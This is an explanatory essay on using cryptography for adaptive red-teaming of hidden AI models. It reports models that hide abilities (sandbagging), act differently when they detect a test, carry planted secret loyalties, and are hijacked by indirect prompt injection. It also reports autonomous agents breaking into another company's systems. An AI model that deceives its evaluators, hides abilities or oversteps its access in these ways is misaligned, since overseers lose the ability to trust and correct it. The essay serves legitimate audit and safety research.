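# Can cryptography support adaptive red-teaming of models that auditors never see?

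## What is the problem, and which cryptographic tools bear on it?

Red-teaming an AI model means searching for inputs that make it fail, for instance by giving dangerous instructions, deceiving its user or showing an ability its developer did not know about. Developers red-team their own models, and the largest also let outside organisations do so, since a company has reasons to go easy on its own product. The provider owns the model and keeps its weights secret. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run or copy it. The auditor tests the model from outside and often has secrets too, especially its prompts, the texts it gives the model.

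Cryptographers have long known ways for two parties to compute a result from secrets that neither reveals to the other. Auditors and providers have begun to try these methods on AI models, mostly with fixed tests, in which the auditor chooses the prompts and the scoring rule before the model answers anything. But red-teamers usually read each reply and write the next prompt to follow up on what they suspect. How well the methods support this adaptive search depends first on what each side wants to hide, and from whom.

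### What each side has to hide

Providers want to keep their models' weights secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training a leading commercial model in the tens of millions of dollars and note that weight security has also become a national-security concern. Providers also protect the architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of the model's layers, because better architectures reach the same performance with less computing and a published design helps competitors. The inference code, which turns weights and a prompt into a reply, can reveal similar techniques. Training data and the details of safeguards are also kept secret. A provider may have a less legitimate reason to hide the exact version of the model under test, since it may gain by showing the auditor one version and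 selling another.

The auditor's prompts lose much of their value once the provider has them. They may end up in the next model's training data, and that model then does well because it has already seen the test. Some prompts are also hazardous in themselves, such as detailed questions about cyberattacks. Methods and scoring rules need protection as well. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from speed, steering wheel position and other signals, and weakened their emission controls the rest of the time. An AI provider would have little need for such a detector, since it usually knows when a test is under way.

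In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a dishonest provider can gain from knowing an audit's contents in advance. They built training data around a known audit, then trained a model on that data in the ordinary way. The model could pass the audit with over 99% accuracy but score under 30% on fresh samples of the same kind. Their audits covered accuracy, fairness and privacy, but a provider that knew which dangerous requests an audit would use could presumably train its model to refuse those and still answer similar ones.

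Sometimes the auditor has to hide its findings too. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is useful to attackers, and a provider that sees it early can block that one prompt without fixing the underlying weakness.

### Why the ordinary arrangements expose one side

In most outside testing, the auditor sends prompts to the provider's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receives replies. The weights stay on those servers, and the provider can read the prompts. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests abstract reasoning, requires every provider to agree to delete its prompts after use. It still calls the set of prompts it sends "semi-private" because it expects some leakage over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

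Providers have their own reasons for keeping prompts. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, the company stores prompts to its strongest models, and their outputs, for 30 days to support its safety work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, one of the covered models. Anthropic has since announced an option, rolling out from autumn 2026, to keep the retained monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it retains neither prompts nor replies after processing a request, but an auditor has no way to check this. Red-teaming also complicates any monitoring for misuse, because a good red-team prompt looks like misuse.

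An auditor using an API also can't be sure which model answered. There are techniques for detecting changed weights from replies alone, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), researchers still need a more rigorous understanding of their limits and have hardly studied whether an outsider could detect other changes, such as a new filter or a new system prompt (the standing instructions a provider gives its model). The provider, meanwhile, gives away some information with every reply. Outsiders have used APIs to infer characteristics of a model, extract training data and train a cheaper imitation on the replies (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

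If the provider handed over the weights, the auditor could run its tests on its own machines without showing them to anyone. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case in which an outside evaluator received the readable weights of a frontier model to protect a benchmark. Two incidents at METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, help explain why providers are reluctant. In March 2026 thieves took an API key from a machine that one of its researchers had set up, and they used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May a group of attackers probed METR's public systems while a faulty query tool left some outputs of private models exposed. METR believes that nobody took sensitive data in either incident, and the stolen key gave access only to public models. A provider could not revoke a copied set of weights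 the way METR could cancel the key.

In a third arrangement, the auditor works at the provider's premises. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. These terms protect the provider thoroughly but leave investigators little room to follow a lead.

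Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for outsiders to test, because they have no public API. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that these models often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions on sale, including access to private code and the ability to launch training runs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use through quarterly summaries written by the company, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for independently verifying those summaries.

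Access to internal models has so far come by invitation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. Each company could redact its non-public information and could silently withdraw at any point before it approved that information for publication. The option to withdraw is more useful to a company that can see results as they come in, which is another reason for an auditor to keep interim findings private. No cryptographic tool can remove the need for the provider's consent, because someone at the provider still has to load the model.

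### The case for privacy on both sides

Bucknall and colleagues use sets to define what they call a mutual privacy problem. Let P<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner M wants to keep private, and R<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator E needs from the owner. P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> are the same sets with the roles swapped. There is a privacy problem if P<sub>M</sub> and R<sub>E</sub> overlap, and it is mutual if P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> overlap as well. The second overlap is less obvious, because the owner doesn't strictly need to read the evaluator's prompts. But the owner does need assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and handles secrets carefully, and the simplest way to get it is to watch the evaluator work.

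A March 2025 position paper argues that outside evaluation of proprietary models is effective only if both sides have privacy, and that existing methods neglect the evaluator's side. The evidence for the second claim was good. One proposed query system required the provider to read and approve all of the auditor's code. Two schemes for proving facts about a hidden model assumed that the provider could see the whole audit. An early trial with protected hardware kept the test questions private but showed the evaluator the model's architecture.

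Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to keeping tests secret. The first is that secret tests may be bad, and without public scrutiny outsiders would not find out. They answer that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and that secrecy could vary with the sensitivity of the material. The second is that providers know their models best and can help an auditor whose methods they understand. Anthropic staff made this point after an audit by METR (then called ARC), whose approach they learned in detail only from the final report. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give the auditor more information about the model and accept that the auditor will sometimes rediscover what the provider already knew.

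That answer seems right for red-teaming, where the provider can share what it knows with the auditor without learning the auditor's plans. But "necessary" is too strong as a general rule, because METR learned a good deal in early 2026 under terms that gave it no cryptographic protection. Privacy for the auditor matters most when the test depends on surprise, the material is dangerous, or the public has to believe a favourable result.

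### What "never see" can mean

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access an auditor can have to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's replies and sometimes its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them. Internals include activations, which are the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it runs, and the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

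A provider can give an auditor quite deep access to a model without revealing its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. A stricter provider also withholds the model's internal activity, which makes the audit less effective. Goyal and colleagues trained small detectors to catch lies told by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output made the crucial difference, while layers further from the output mattered much less.

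Under the strictest reading, the auditor does not see even the model's replies. Software scores them and releases only a total. A total can be enough for a fixed test, but it doesn't let an auditor choose the next prompt based on the last reply. How much the auditor can see therefore limits how adaptive the search can be. If the provider must not learn the prompts, it must not read the replies either, because a reply usually reveals what the prompt was about.

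### Four tools

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets parties compute a function of their secret inputs while learning only the output. The standard example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their balances. In one common method, each splits their balance into two random-looking shares. A balance of 7 might become 52 and 55, which add up to 7 if counting restarts at 0 after 99. Each millionaire keeps one share and gives the other away, and nobody can learn anything about the balance from a single share. The two then compute on the shares, exchanging messages when a step requires it, and combine the resulting shares to get the answer. In an audit, the secret inputs are the model's weights and the prompt. The protocol does not stop a millionaire from entering a false balance, or a provider from entering a different model. Some versions spread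 the work over three or more computers and are secure only if the operators do not pool what they hold.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and decrypting the result gives the correct answer. One millionaire could send their encrypted balance to the other, who would compare it with their own and return a result that only the first can decrypt. Similarly, an auditor could encrypt its prompts, and the provider would run its model on them without being able to read them. Alternatively, the provider could encrypt its model and the auditor could run it. Tlaie and Farrell judged FHE far from ready for modern language models.

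A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about a secret is true and reveals nothing else about the secret. Audits combine it with a commitment, a short public value that represents a set of weights. According to Luck and colleagues, the commitment must leak nothing about the weights, and the provider must be unable to open it later to different ones. The provider publishes the commitment, then proves for each reply that the committed weights produced it from the given prompt. To make these proofs in the usual way, the provider must know all the data involved, so it sees the auditor's prompts. Similarly, a millionaire could prove that a committed balance exceeds one million, but would have to know a rival's balance to prove that the committed balance exceeds it.

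An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), uses hardware to protect data. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them, so the data stay confidential even if an attacker controls the machine's operating system. Trask and colleagues explain how an outsider can check remotely what software an enclave is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses a key derived from them to sign a fingerprint of the exact software it is running. This signed statement is called an attestation. The two millionaires would agree on a program that compares their balances and then deletes them, check the attestation, and only then send in their balances. The balances stay private only if the program protects them, because a chip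 will also attest to software that leaks its inputs. Tlaie and Farrell doubted in 2025 that enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters, but Trask and colleagues have since run a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in one.

The tools can be combined. For example, adding a commitment to an MPC protocol stops the provider from changing models between rounds. The table describes each tool on its own, in its usual form.

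| Tool | Who stays blind to what | Does it show that the right model ran? | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | The provider does not see the prompts; the auditor does not see the weights | No. Stricter versions show that the parties followed the protocol, whatever weights the provider entered | Mathematics and, in versions with several computers, operators that do not collude |
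| Fully homomorphic encryption | The provider sees neither prompts nor replies; the auditor does not see the weights | No | Mathematics |
| Zero-knowledge proof with a commitment | The auditor does not see the weights; the provider sees the prompts | Yes, in the sense that the reply came from the committed weights | Mathematics |
| Enclave with attestation | The provider does not see the prompts, the auditor does not see the weights, and the machine's operator sees neither | It shows which software ran, and which weights if that software also records their fingerprint | The chip maker, an operator that does not collude with it, and the software inside |

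## What does adaptive red-teaming need that a fixed test does not?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model gives unsafe medication advice. The auditor asks whether someone can take two cold remedies that contain the same painkiller, and the model correctly warns of an overdose. The auditor then rewords the question, asks it in another language, and puts it at the end of a long conversation, using each reply to decide what to change next.

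A fixed test can match an adaptive search only by trying every combination, which for ten wordings, ten languages and five conversation lengths means 500 versions of each question. An adaptive auditor could try the ten wordings, keep the one that drew the weakest answer, try it in the ten languages and then vary the length, which takes 25 attempts. This works only if weaknesses carry over from one step to the next, for example if a wording that weakens the model's answer in English also does so in Khmer. The auditor also needs at least a graded score for each attempt, because a pass or fail gives little indication of which wording came closest to working.

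### Four levels of adaptivity

At level 1 the prompts are fixed. The auditor writes every version of the question beforehand, runs them all and counts the unsafe answers. Fixed prompts can still form a conversation. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) used 500 three-turn scripts in which a user plans to treat a serious illness without a doctor, and sent the same user turns to eight models whatever the models replied. The infrastructure has to keep the earlier turns for the model to see, but nobody has to read the replies until the end.

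At level 2, an approved program does the searching. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts from an exam question the model has answered correctly. It can alter the question only in six permitted ways, and it reads each reply before choosing the next alteration, for up to five rounds. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated patients hold conversations of up to ten turns with medical triage chatbots over WhatsApp, and each message depends on the earlier ones. Both sides can inspect the program that writes such prompts, but nobody knows the prompts in advance.

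At level 3, the auditor reads each reply before writing the next prompt. A pharmacist might notice that the model's French answer mixes up two brand names and follow up, even though nobody had planned to test brand names. The auditor therefore has to receive replies during the session and be able to send the model prompts that nobody has reviewed.

The replies also have to come quickly. At the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with several companies' models, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. Each person had 50 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. If half the messages came from people, each person sent about 37 prompts, or one about every 80 seconds. If each reply had taken five minutes, each person could have sent only ten.

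At level 4 the auditor also writes new measuring code during the session. Our pharmacist's colleague may suspect that the model is more careful when a question looks like a test, and write a small detector for signs of this in the model's activations. The infrastructure then has to run code the provider has not reviewed, close to the weights the provider wants to protect.

| Level | Memory of earlier turns | Fast replies | Prompts not known in advance | Code not known in advance | Access to internal activity |
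|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed prompts | Within each scripted conversation | Not needed | No | No | Optional, with measurements agreed beforehand |
| 2. Approved program | Within conversations, and usually across them | Useful, since they shorten the whole run | Yes, from the program | No | Optional, with measurements agreed beforehand |
| 3. Auditor picks each prompt | Yes, and the auditor must be able to read it | Needed, within a minute or so | Yes, from the auditor | No | Optional, with measurements agreed beforehand |
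| 4. Auditor also writes code | Yes, including earlier measurements | Needed | Yes | Yes | Usually needed |

### How much more does adaptive testing find?

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) describes the closest published match to the medication example. Sheoran and Hao put 466 patient-safety questions to GPT-4.1-mini and followed each with three more messages. In one version, they fixed the follow-ups in advance. In another, an AI model rewrote each follow-up after seeing the reply but kept to a set order of tactics. In the last, the AI model read the whole conversation and chose its own approach. About 35% of first replies were unsafe in every version. By the fourth reply, the unsafe share was 58.6% with fixed follow-ups, 59.7% with rewritten ones and 78.8% when the AI model chose its own approach.

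So rewording within a set plan added about one percentage point, and choosing what to try next added another 19. The "free" attacker was a program, so this is evidence for a flexible kind of level 2, not for human testers. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, which may have affected the scores.

Jamil and Schmitt's fixed scripts also drew unsafe advice, in 26.4% of first replies and at some point in 71.6% of conversations. An auditor with only a fixed test would benefit from making its conversations longer before trying to make them adaptive.

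Adaptive pressure doesn't always raise the failure rate. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced the same free attacker as GPT-4.1-mini, its rate of unsafe replies fell from 31.8% to 4.1%. A single-question test would have rated the two models about equal. The attacker was not strong, since about half of its second messages to GPT-4.1-mini just restated the request. When Sheoran and Hao had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attack a copy of itself, 49.4% of second replies were unsafe, compared with 28.3% under the weaker attacker. But Claude refused to write more than half of the final messages, and the software passed its refusals to the target as if a patient had sent them, which spoiled the later results. A person reading along would have noticed, which is one reason to keep level 3 available even when a program does most of the searching.

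Pan and colleagues reported a much larger effect. Under their program, the median model gave wrong answers to 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. But they compared the altered questions with the originals, not with a fixed set of altered questions. The 94% therefore includes the effects of harder questions and extra attempts, and the result doesn't show how much adaptation contributed.

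Security researchers have compared fixed and adaptive tests more directly, mostly on agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email. An attacker may try to hijack an agent with instructions hidden in the material it reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously tests its Gemini models with programs that adapt to each version. A set of 1,799 prompts developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. New searches against Gemini 2.5 had a success rate of 94.6% in the worst of six combinations of method and task, and between 0% and 59.6% in the others. Google would have overestimated the model's safety if it had used only the fixed set.

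The same team also tested three search methods against eight defences for Gemini 2.0. Adaptive attacks did at least as well as non-adaptive ones in 16 of the 24 combinations. In the other eight, attacks prepared against an undefended model worked better, possibly because the search got too little useful feedback from the defended model. An auditor should therefore keep a fixed set of attacks alongside the adaptive search.

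The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute ran a similar comparison. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. Attacks that the two institutes developed for that model succeeded in 81%, on tasks they had set aside during development. But CAISI also found that on five tasks, trying each attack 25 times without adapting it raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A fair comparison therefore has to give the fixed test as many attempts as the adaptive one. Sheoran and Hao's comparison did, at least in the number of messages per conversation, so their gap of about 20 points is a better guide than the larger figures.

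In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

There is less evidence on changing the language. In the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), run by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, a participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract protected data from an app in English, while one simple question was enough in Khmer. This is a single case about data leaks, not medical advice, but it shows how much a fixed English test could miss. Fixed tests also cover only the combinations that someone has thought to build. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) was the first to combine medical questions, Japanese and multi-turn conversations.

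### Does the auditor need to see inside the model?

An auditor can reach level 3 with black-box access, working from the model's replies alone. Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn this way. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that black-box tests cannot reliably detect abilities that a model suppresses, covert mechanisms, or hazardous knowledge that a developer has not fully removed. It also proposes a hardware-protected way to give auditors deeper access.

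Models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Ordinary black-box access does not allow such editing. Reading a model's chain of thought may not be enough to detect this awareness. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while measurements of its internal activity suggested unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time.

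Internal access did not let auditors reliably identify models that hid abilities in a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which hid some of their abilities, and a second team tried to find those two. With 160 person-hours, black-box methods and detectors trained on activations, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. The detectors picked up signs of deception that the black-box methods had missed, but harmless quirks planted by the first team also triggered them. The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both models that had been hiding abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest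 models too, so a rise in performance did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

Others think black-box audits can achieve more than this suggests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, but argues that it has advantages because the same methods work on any model and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The claim about results is hard to maintain if a model behaves differently when tested.

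*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental support for the black-box side. The benchmark contains 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalties, that the models don't admit to when asked. The researchers gave an AI investigator different tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box and used a second model to generate varied prompts. They raised the success rate to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Tools that read or altered internal activity did worse than these three, and one did worse than ordinary chat.

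The figures make the ordinary API look somewhat better than it is, because the three best tools relied on control over the raw text that the model continues, which a chat interface does not provide. The weak results for internal tools may also be partly due to the investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced useful evidence on their own often failed to help it, because it used them too little or could not tell the useful evidence from the noise. A human specialist might do better with the same tools.

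In the medication example, black-box access should give the auditor much of what they need, because unsafe advice appears in the reply. Internal access helps more when the auditor suspects that the model is withholding something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more scrutiny. It also reports a gap between the secure arrangements that are possible and those already in place.

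### How large is a realistic campaign?

A reference campaign of 10,000 conversations makes it easier to compare the resources that different tools need. Each conversation has 1,024 tokens, 200 of them written by the model, so the campaign has 10.24 million tokens, 2 million of them written by the model. The written tokens matter most for speed, because a model can read a prompt's tokens together but normally writes its own one at a time.

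The campaign has a little over half as many conversations as the DEF CON event, which spread 17,469 across models from eight organisations. It is far larger than most medical exercises. Jamil and Schmitt held 500 conversations with each model, and *MedRiskEval* (2025) mentions a red team of 80 clinicians, trainees and engineers that worked through 376 cases. Public competitions can be bigger. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, or about 19,000 per model, and every model failed at least once.

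Automated searches easily reach this scale. Pan and colleagues' program used about 100 million tokens on 15 models, an average of 6.7 million each. At Google DeepMind, each successful search against Gemini 2.5 took between 1,560 and 12,519 queries, so 10,000 conversations might be enough for only a handful of searches, or less than one.

The reference campaign's conversations are fairly short. The model writes 200 tokens in each, which is only 50 per reply if it replies four times, as in Sheoran and Hao's experiment. Jamil and Schmitt allowed up to 2,000. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens per conversation, it would write 10 million in total, five times as many as in the reference campaign.

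The campaign's 10,000 conversations would take human testers about 1,070 hours, or a full working week for 27 people. This assumes the pace at DEF CON, where a conversation took about 6.4 minutes if everyone used their full 50 minutes. Outside auditors rarely have that much time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a longer visit, in which one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. At the DEF CON pace, three 40-hour weeks would allow about 1,100 conversations. A small team would have to leave most of the 10,000 to a program and spend its own time following up on what the program finds.

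## Can a hidden prompt be run on a hidden model by secure computation, round after round?

In theory, it can, and cryptographers have known how since the early 2000s. Two parties can repeat a secure computation as often as they like, even if each input depends on earlier outputs. In practice the computation is very slow. With full encryption, a model of 8 billion parameters takes over a minute to generate a token, and the strongest commercial models are probably a hundred times larger.

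### The ideal service

Suppose the provider and the auditor trusted the same third party. The provider would give this party its weights W once. In each round i, the auditor would send the party a prompt x<sub>i</sub> and receive the reply y<sub>i</sub> = f(W, x<sub>i</sub>), where f is the program that runs the model. The prompt could include earlier turns of a conversation. The provider would learn only the length of each message.

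Cryptographers try to replace this third party with a protocol that is just as safe. To prove this, they construct a simulator, a program that receives only what one party would receive from the ideal service and must produce a fake record of everything that party would see in the real protocol. If nobody can distinguish the fake record from a real one, that party learns nothing extra from the protocol. The provider's simulator receives only the lengths, so the provider cannot learn anything more about the prompts from the real messages.

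An adaptive auditor chooses each prompt x<sub>i</sub> based on the earlier outputs y<sub>1</sub>, ..., y<sub>i−1</sub>. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000) gave general definitions of this kind of security and showed that it survives composition. If a larger procedure is safe when it calls an ideal service, it stays safe when a secure protocol replaces that service. An audit session is such a procedure, so we can replace the ideal service with the real protocol one round at a time without anyone noticing. If an attacker's advantage in one round is at most ε, it is at most nε after n rounds, and designers make ε small enough that even millions of rounds don't matter. The argument works however the auditor picks its prompts, because the simulation has to succeed for every possible input.

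A provider may also serve several auditors at once. Canetti's *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (2000) extended the result to protocols that run alongside any others. *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* (Canetti, Lindell and colleagues, 2002) then gave protocols that meet this stricter standard. These protocols assume a shared reference string, which is public data that no party could manipulate.

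Adaptivity therefore doesn't break the protocol's security. But the theorem only guarantees security relative to the ideal service, which may itself reveal too much. If f returned the weights, even a perfectly secure protocol would give them to the auditor. This matters most at level 4, where the auditor's new code changes f during the session. Ordinary replies also reveal something about the model, however they are computed.

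The ideal service also stores W once, so a real protocol needs a commitment, or something like it, to match it on this point.

### One token under homomorphic encryption

A language model writes one token at a time, and under FHE each token takes a round trip between the auditor and the provider. The auditor encrypts its prompt with a key only it holds. The provider runs the model on the encrypted prompt and returns encrypted scores for the possible next tokens. The auditor decrypts the scores, picks a token, encrypts it and sends it back, and the provider runs the model again.

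Most of this work uses CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate numbers. CKKS can add and multiply, which is enough for the model's linear steps, where it multiplies numbers by weights and sums the results. The non-linear steps need exponentials, square roots or division, which CKKS can't do directly, so the provider approximates them with polynomials. An encrypted value can also go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before it needs a slow operation called bootstrapping, which makes more multiplications possible. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, took 3.02 seconds per token on a graphics processor (GPU), including 1.78 seconds for bootstrapping.

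The polynomials are accurate only within a certain range. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source FHE system for Llama 3 8B. They measured the range of values the model produces on sample texts and widened it by a factor of 1.2, but acknowledge that this can't guarantee that every input stays within range. Red-team prompts are unusual by design, so they seem more likely than most to push the model out of range. The encrypted model could then fail where the unencrypted model wouldn't, or work where it would fail, so an auditor would need to repeat important findings on the unencrypted model.

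Models keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. Cachemir's main advance was a way to keep and extend this cache under encryption. The encrypted cache takes about 17 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens, the length of a conversation in the reference campaign. The provider has to hold this much for every open conversation while the auditor decides what to ask next. The model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes in the form the encrypted computation needs.

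Encryption hides the prompt from the provider, but it doesn't automatically hide the weights from the auditor, who has the key. Each decrypted CKKS result contains a small error. *HE-OFT* (2026), which describes a system for fine-tuning models under encryption, notes that this error depends partly on the values used in the computation. In an audit, those values include the weights. A scheme has circuit privacy if the result reveals nothing about the computation except its answer, and providers can usually achieve this by adding a lot of random noise to the result before returning it.

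Yu, Soto and colleagues aim to hide both the weights and the prompt, and they rely on the security of the CKKS encryption scheme for both. This works for the prompt, but the standard CKKS guarantee only protects against people who don't have the key. The auditor has the key, so hiding the weights from the auditor needs a separate argument. Fan and colleagues avoid the issue by treating the weights as public. In their system, the user's machine looks up each token's embedding in the model's embedding table.

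### One token by multi-party computation

In MPC between two parties, the auditor and the provider hold random-looking shares of every number in the computation. To add two numbers, each party adds its own shares. For multiplication, they first need shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab, without either party knowing a, b or c. To multiply x by y, they reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random because a and b are random. Then

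xy = c + db + ea + de,

and each party can work out its share of the right-hand side alone. For example, if x = 7, y = 3, a = 12 and b = 5, then c = 60, d = −5 and e = −2, and the sum is 60 − 25 − 24 + 10 = 21.

The parties must never use the same random numbers twice. If they masked x and a later number x′ with the same a, anyone could subtract the two revealed values and get x − x′. An adaptive auditor often changes only a few words between prompts, and if masks were reused, the provider could see which numbers had changed. So every token needs fresh random numbers, which the parties can prepare in advance because they don't depend on the prompt.

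The parties can compute a whole linear layer with one exchange of messages. Non-linear steps need many more exchanges because they involve comparing numbers that neither party can see. In ordinary computing, matrix multiplications take most of the time. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports that in secure computation, the non-linear steps take most of the time instead.

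One way to make them more efficient is function secret sharing, which *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses. The two parties reveal x + r, where x is the hidden value and r is a random mask, and each applies a key prepared beforehand to this sum. Their results are shares of the answer, such as whether x is above a threshold. The parties exchange few messages, but the keys are very large, and a third party, the dealer, usually has to prepare them. The auditor and the provider could run the two computers themselves, but both would have to trust the dealer not to help the other side.

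MPC also reveals the model's architecture to the auditor, since both parties carry out the same steps, and some providers would rather keep it secret. Das and colleagues found that private inference systems usually leave the architecture and the length of the text visible, even when they hide the weights.

### What if one side cheats?

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may do anything. Of the 62 systems Das and colleagues reviewed, 49 are meant to hide both the input and the model. But 55 of the 62 assume everyone is honest but curious, and only four allow for malicious parties.

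The weaker assumption may be reasonable to make about the auditor, who has signed a contract and has a reputation to protect. It's harder to accept about the provider, since audits exist partly because a provider may have reasons to cheat.

A cheating provider can learn part of an adaptive auditor's key by watching how the auditor reacts to results. Under FHE, the provider could return a result that decrypts to sensible text if a certain digit of the key is 0, and to nonsense if it is 1. An auditor who gets nonsense will probably ask again, which reveals the digit. An auditor who sends a fixed list of prompts regardless of the results doesn't reveal it this way. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) describes it as well known that no homomorphic scheme is secure against attackers who can have messages of their own making decrypted. This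 is consistent with Canetti's theorem, which requires each round to be secure against the same kind of attacker.

To prevent this, the provider could prove that it computed each result correctly, which adds to the cost.

### How decrypted results can reveal the key

With CKKS, even an honest-but-curious party can recover the secret key if it sees decrypted results. Li and Micciancio discovered this in work they published in 2021. In simplified form, CKKS encrypts a message m with a secret key s as a pair of numbers (a, b). The number a is random, e is a small random error, and

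b = m + e − as,

where all arithmetic wraps around at some large number. To decrypt, the key's owner computes b + as and gets m + e. An exact scheme then rounds off the error. CKKS leaves it in, because its users only need approximate answers, and this makes it much faster.

But anyone who has the pair (a, b) and learns m + e can subtract b, which leaves a·s, and then divide by a to get the key s. Suppose s = 3, a = 7, m = 40 and e = 1, so b = 41 − 21 = 20. An observer who sees the decrypted value 41 computes 41 − 20 = 21 and divides by 7 to get the key, 3. If the owner had rounded the result to 40, the observer would have got 40 − 20 = 20, which doesn't give the key. Real keys have thousands of digits and real ciphertexts have been through long computations, but the attack still took only seconds. It worked against all the main open-source libraries that offered CKKS.

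If the auditor holds the key, the provider can use this attack only when the auditor discloses decrypted numbers. That might happen if the auditor's report lists exact probabilities, or if the provider has the right to review results before publication. The provider could then decrypt every prompt from the session. Disclosing only the text is much safer, because choosing a token has an effect similar to rounding.

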